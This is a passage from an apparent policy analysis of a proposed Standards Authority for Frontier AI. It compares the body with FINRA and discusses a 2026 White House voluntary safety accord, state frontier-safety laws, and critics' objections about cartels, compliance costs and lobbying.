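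More testing would be welcome, but developers give CAISI access to their models voluntarily. A developer with limited staff time might give SAFA the early version and the engineers to explain it, and give CAISI whatever was left. CAISI would then know less, even with more testing overall. The companies could avoid this by promising to give CAISI everything they give SAFA, at the same time.

### What gives FINRA its power

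The companies based their plan on FINRA, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). This work would have little effect without three things that federal law provides.

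First, a firm that buys and sells securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA, so it can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA can also fine its members, suspend them or expel them, and an expelled firm usually has to stop doing that business. In 2021, FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million over outages and misleading information, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Finally, the SEC supervises FINRA. Most changes to FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and a firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a court.

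The SEC's supervision of FINRA protects the public from the industry's self-interest, and it also protects firms from FINRA. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The court was worried about a private body using government power without a government agency in control.

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the plan reported in September.

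| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Generally required by law | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory for frontier models later | Not decided, with no law requiring it |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | No US release for a model that fails, once testing is compulsory | Not set out |
| Government supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None |
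| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not set out, but presumably the companies |
| Outsiders in charge | Public governors outnumber industry ones | Independent experts and open-source representatives on the board | Some outsiders among the names discussed |

SAFA would therefore be a private body like FINRA, but so far it would have none of FINRA's legal powers. It could gain some powers by contract, since members of a private club can agree to pay fines. But a company that disliked a fine could leave and lose only its membership. Expulsion would be an even weaker threat in a body with three founders, because if they shared the costs equally, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its income.

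Losing government supervision also increases the legal risk. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer, without telling him why. The Supreme Court found that this broke antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review such an order. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commissions, normally a blatant offence, because the SEC supervised the rates. A version of SAFA with a federal supervisor might get similar protection if Congress set it up that way. Without one, SAFA would be in a similar position to the exchange in *Silver* whenever it punished somebody. This risk may help explain why the functions reported in September do not include the power to coordinate a slowdown.

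Even FINRA's full powers don't guarantee that it will detect misconduct. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member, but neither FINRA nor the SEC discovered his fraud, one of the largest in history, before he confessed.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

Five days after the SAFA report, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* summarises its four points as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

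According to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies should have controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They should give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. An outside auditor should assess the controls under fairly broad requirements, and a committee of independent directors should review reports on how well the controls are working.

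Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Nvidia and xAI have never joined the Forum, and two Forum members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign. The chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had opposed a new standards body, but both companies were willing to accept auditors as long as no such body was created.

The accord has no legal force of its own, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally pursues companies for deceiving the public, including by breaking published promises. The commission might still bring a case against a company that signed the accord and then misled customers about its audits, although Trump chose its chairman.

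In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. One obvious question is who counts as a qualified auditor. SAFA's certification system could settle this, so the accord gives the three companies a new reason to build SAFA, even though the accord doesn't mention government backing for the plan.

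### Rules that a company could not decline

States have gone furthest in adopting binding rules. By August 2026, three had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), a policy group that published a plan for federal regulation that month. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows penalties if they break it, but each company writes its own. ARI wanted the federal government to set minimum standards for what every framework must contain, which would stop companies from protecting themselves from penalties by writing vague promises.

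Amodei also continued to press for legislation and published principles for it in November. His proposed federal agency and ARI's minimum standards would both bind unwilling developers, which SAFA can't do. Hassabis's proposal would eventually have done the same.

Congress was unlikely to act soon. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Trump still opposed federal legislation. Elsewhere, Stan reported that 21 countries and the EU had called on 22 September for international oversight of frontier AI.

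The alternative to industry rules in the US may have been informal government control, however, rather than no rules. ARI complained that the administration was already regularly preventing the release of frontier models using criteria it had not specified. The White House says it doesn't approve releases. If ARI is right, developers faced compulsion without the advantages of a law, such as published criteria and a right of appeal. That would help explain why some of them wanted a standards body so badly.

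### The objections

Some critics think companies shouldn't police themselves at all. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. The three companies have a partial answer, since they first asked for federal oversight and OpenAI says it would welcome federal requirements. But the critics are judging the body the companies now plan to build, which would have no outside supervisor.

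In a blog post on 13 September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and whose interests they protect. Other critics worry especially about developers of open models, who might have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

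Compliance costs are one way this could happen. Suppose passing SAFA's tests and audits costs $10 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for a newcomer with $50 million. 财联社 similarly notes that the OECD had already warned that high fixed costs and scarce computing power make it hard to enter the AI market.

Hassabis's proposal contained a reasonable reply. It would exempt models below the frontier, let any organisation qualify as a frontier lab by building a good enough model, and give open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption would protect most startups, but not a small company that builds an unusually good model, which is the newcomer established companies have most reason to fear. Nobody has said whether SAFA would keep the open-source seats.

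According to 李, the working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards might cover them later if their models were capable enough. This would reduce the burden on them but leave a large gap in coverage. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a standards body concerned with misuse would want to know about the most capable ones early. In July, Meta was also the last major American holdout from pre-release government testing, according to The Next Web (2026). A narrow SAFA would mostly examine companies that already accept outside scrutiny, but broadening it would make it look more like Gomez's cartel unless the newcomers helped to run it.

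The third objection is that SAFA would become a substitute for law. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that such bodies don't necessarily solve the problems of governing AI, and that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions to respond to public concern. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said after the Joint Commitment that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

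Zuckerberg answered that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do. Hassabis described his voluntary tests in much the same way. That answer is fair if somebody has a plan for the next step. Hassabis's plan was for the government to make the tests compulsory once they worked. SAFA's founders could do something similar by publishing a date on which they will ask Congress to take over supervision. Otherwise, legislators who would rather not act can easily use SAFA's existence as a reason to wait.

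### Can a rule-writing body say it doesn't lobby?

Asking Congress for supervision would be lobbying. The reports about SAFA don't mention a rule like the Forum's against lobbying, but the founders may want one for the same reason, to make the body's technical judgements credible.

Under US law, SAFA could truthfully say that it didn't lobby, provided it was careful about commenting on legislation. It could freely write and publish a safety test. But if a senator introduced a bill requiring every frontier model to pass that test, SAFA's staff would do best to leave any comment to the founders' own lobbyists, because the tax rules for business leagues treat even a balanced analysis of a bill as lobbying if it is sent to Congress.

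The claim is harder to defend in ordinary language. Hassabis intended from the beginning for his voluntary tests to become a legal condition of release. A body that designs a rule hoping governments will adopt it is trying to influence the law. It may have more influence than a lobbyist, because legislators with little technical knowledge are likely to copy most of a finished standard if they are given one.

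Standards organisations routinely write rules that governments adopt, without being called lobbyists. State and local governments copy the privately written electrical code, and since 1996 federal law has required US agencies to use private standards instead of writing their own where practical. But the policy favours "voluntary consensus" standards, developed through a process that is open to everyone affected, balanced between different interests and subject to appeal. These conditions distinguish a technical standard from a list of what an industry wants. On the reported facts, SAFA would not yet meet them, because three companies were drafting rules in private for a whole industry.

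The companies could fix that by publishing drafts, answering objections and giving votes to people like Gomez and to independent scientists. The founders would still do their own lobbying. OpenAI has asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves, and Altman called for national and international standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. If governments agree, they will need a text to start from, and SAFA could have one ready.
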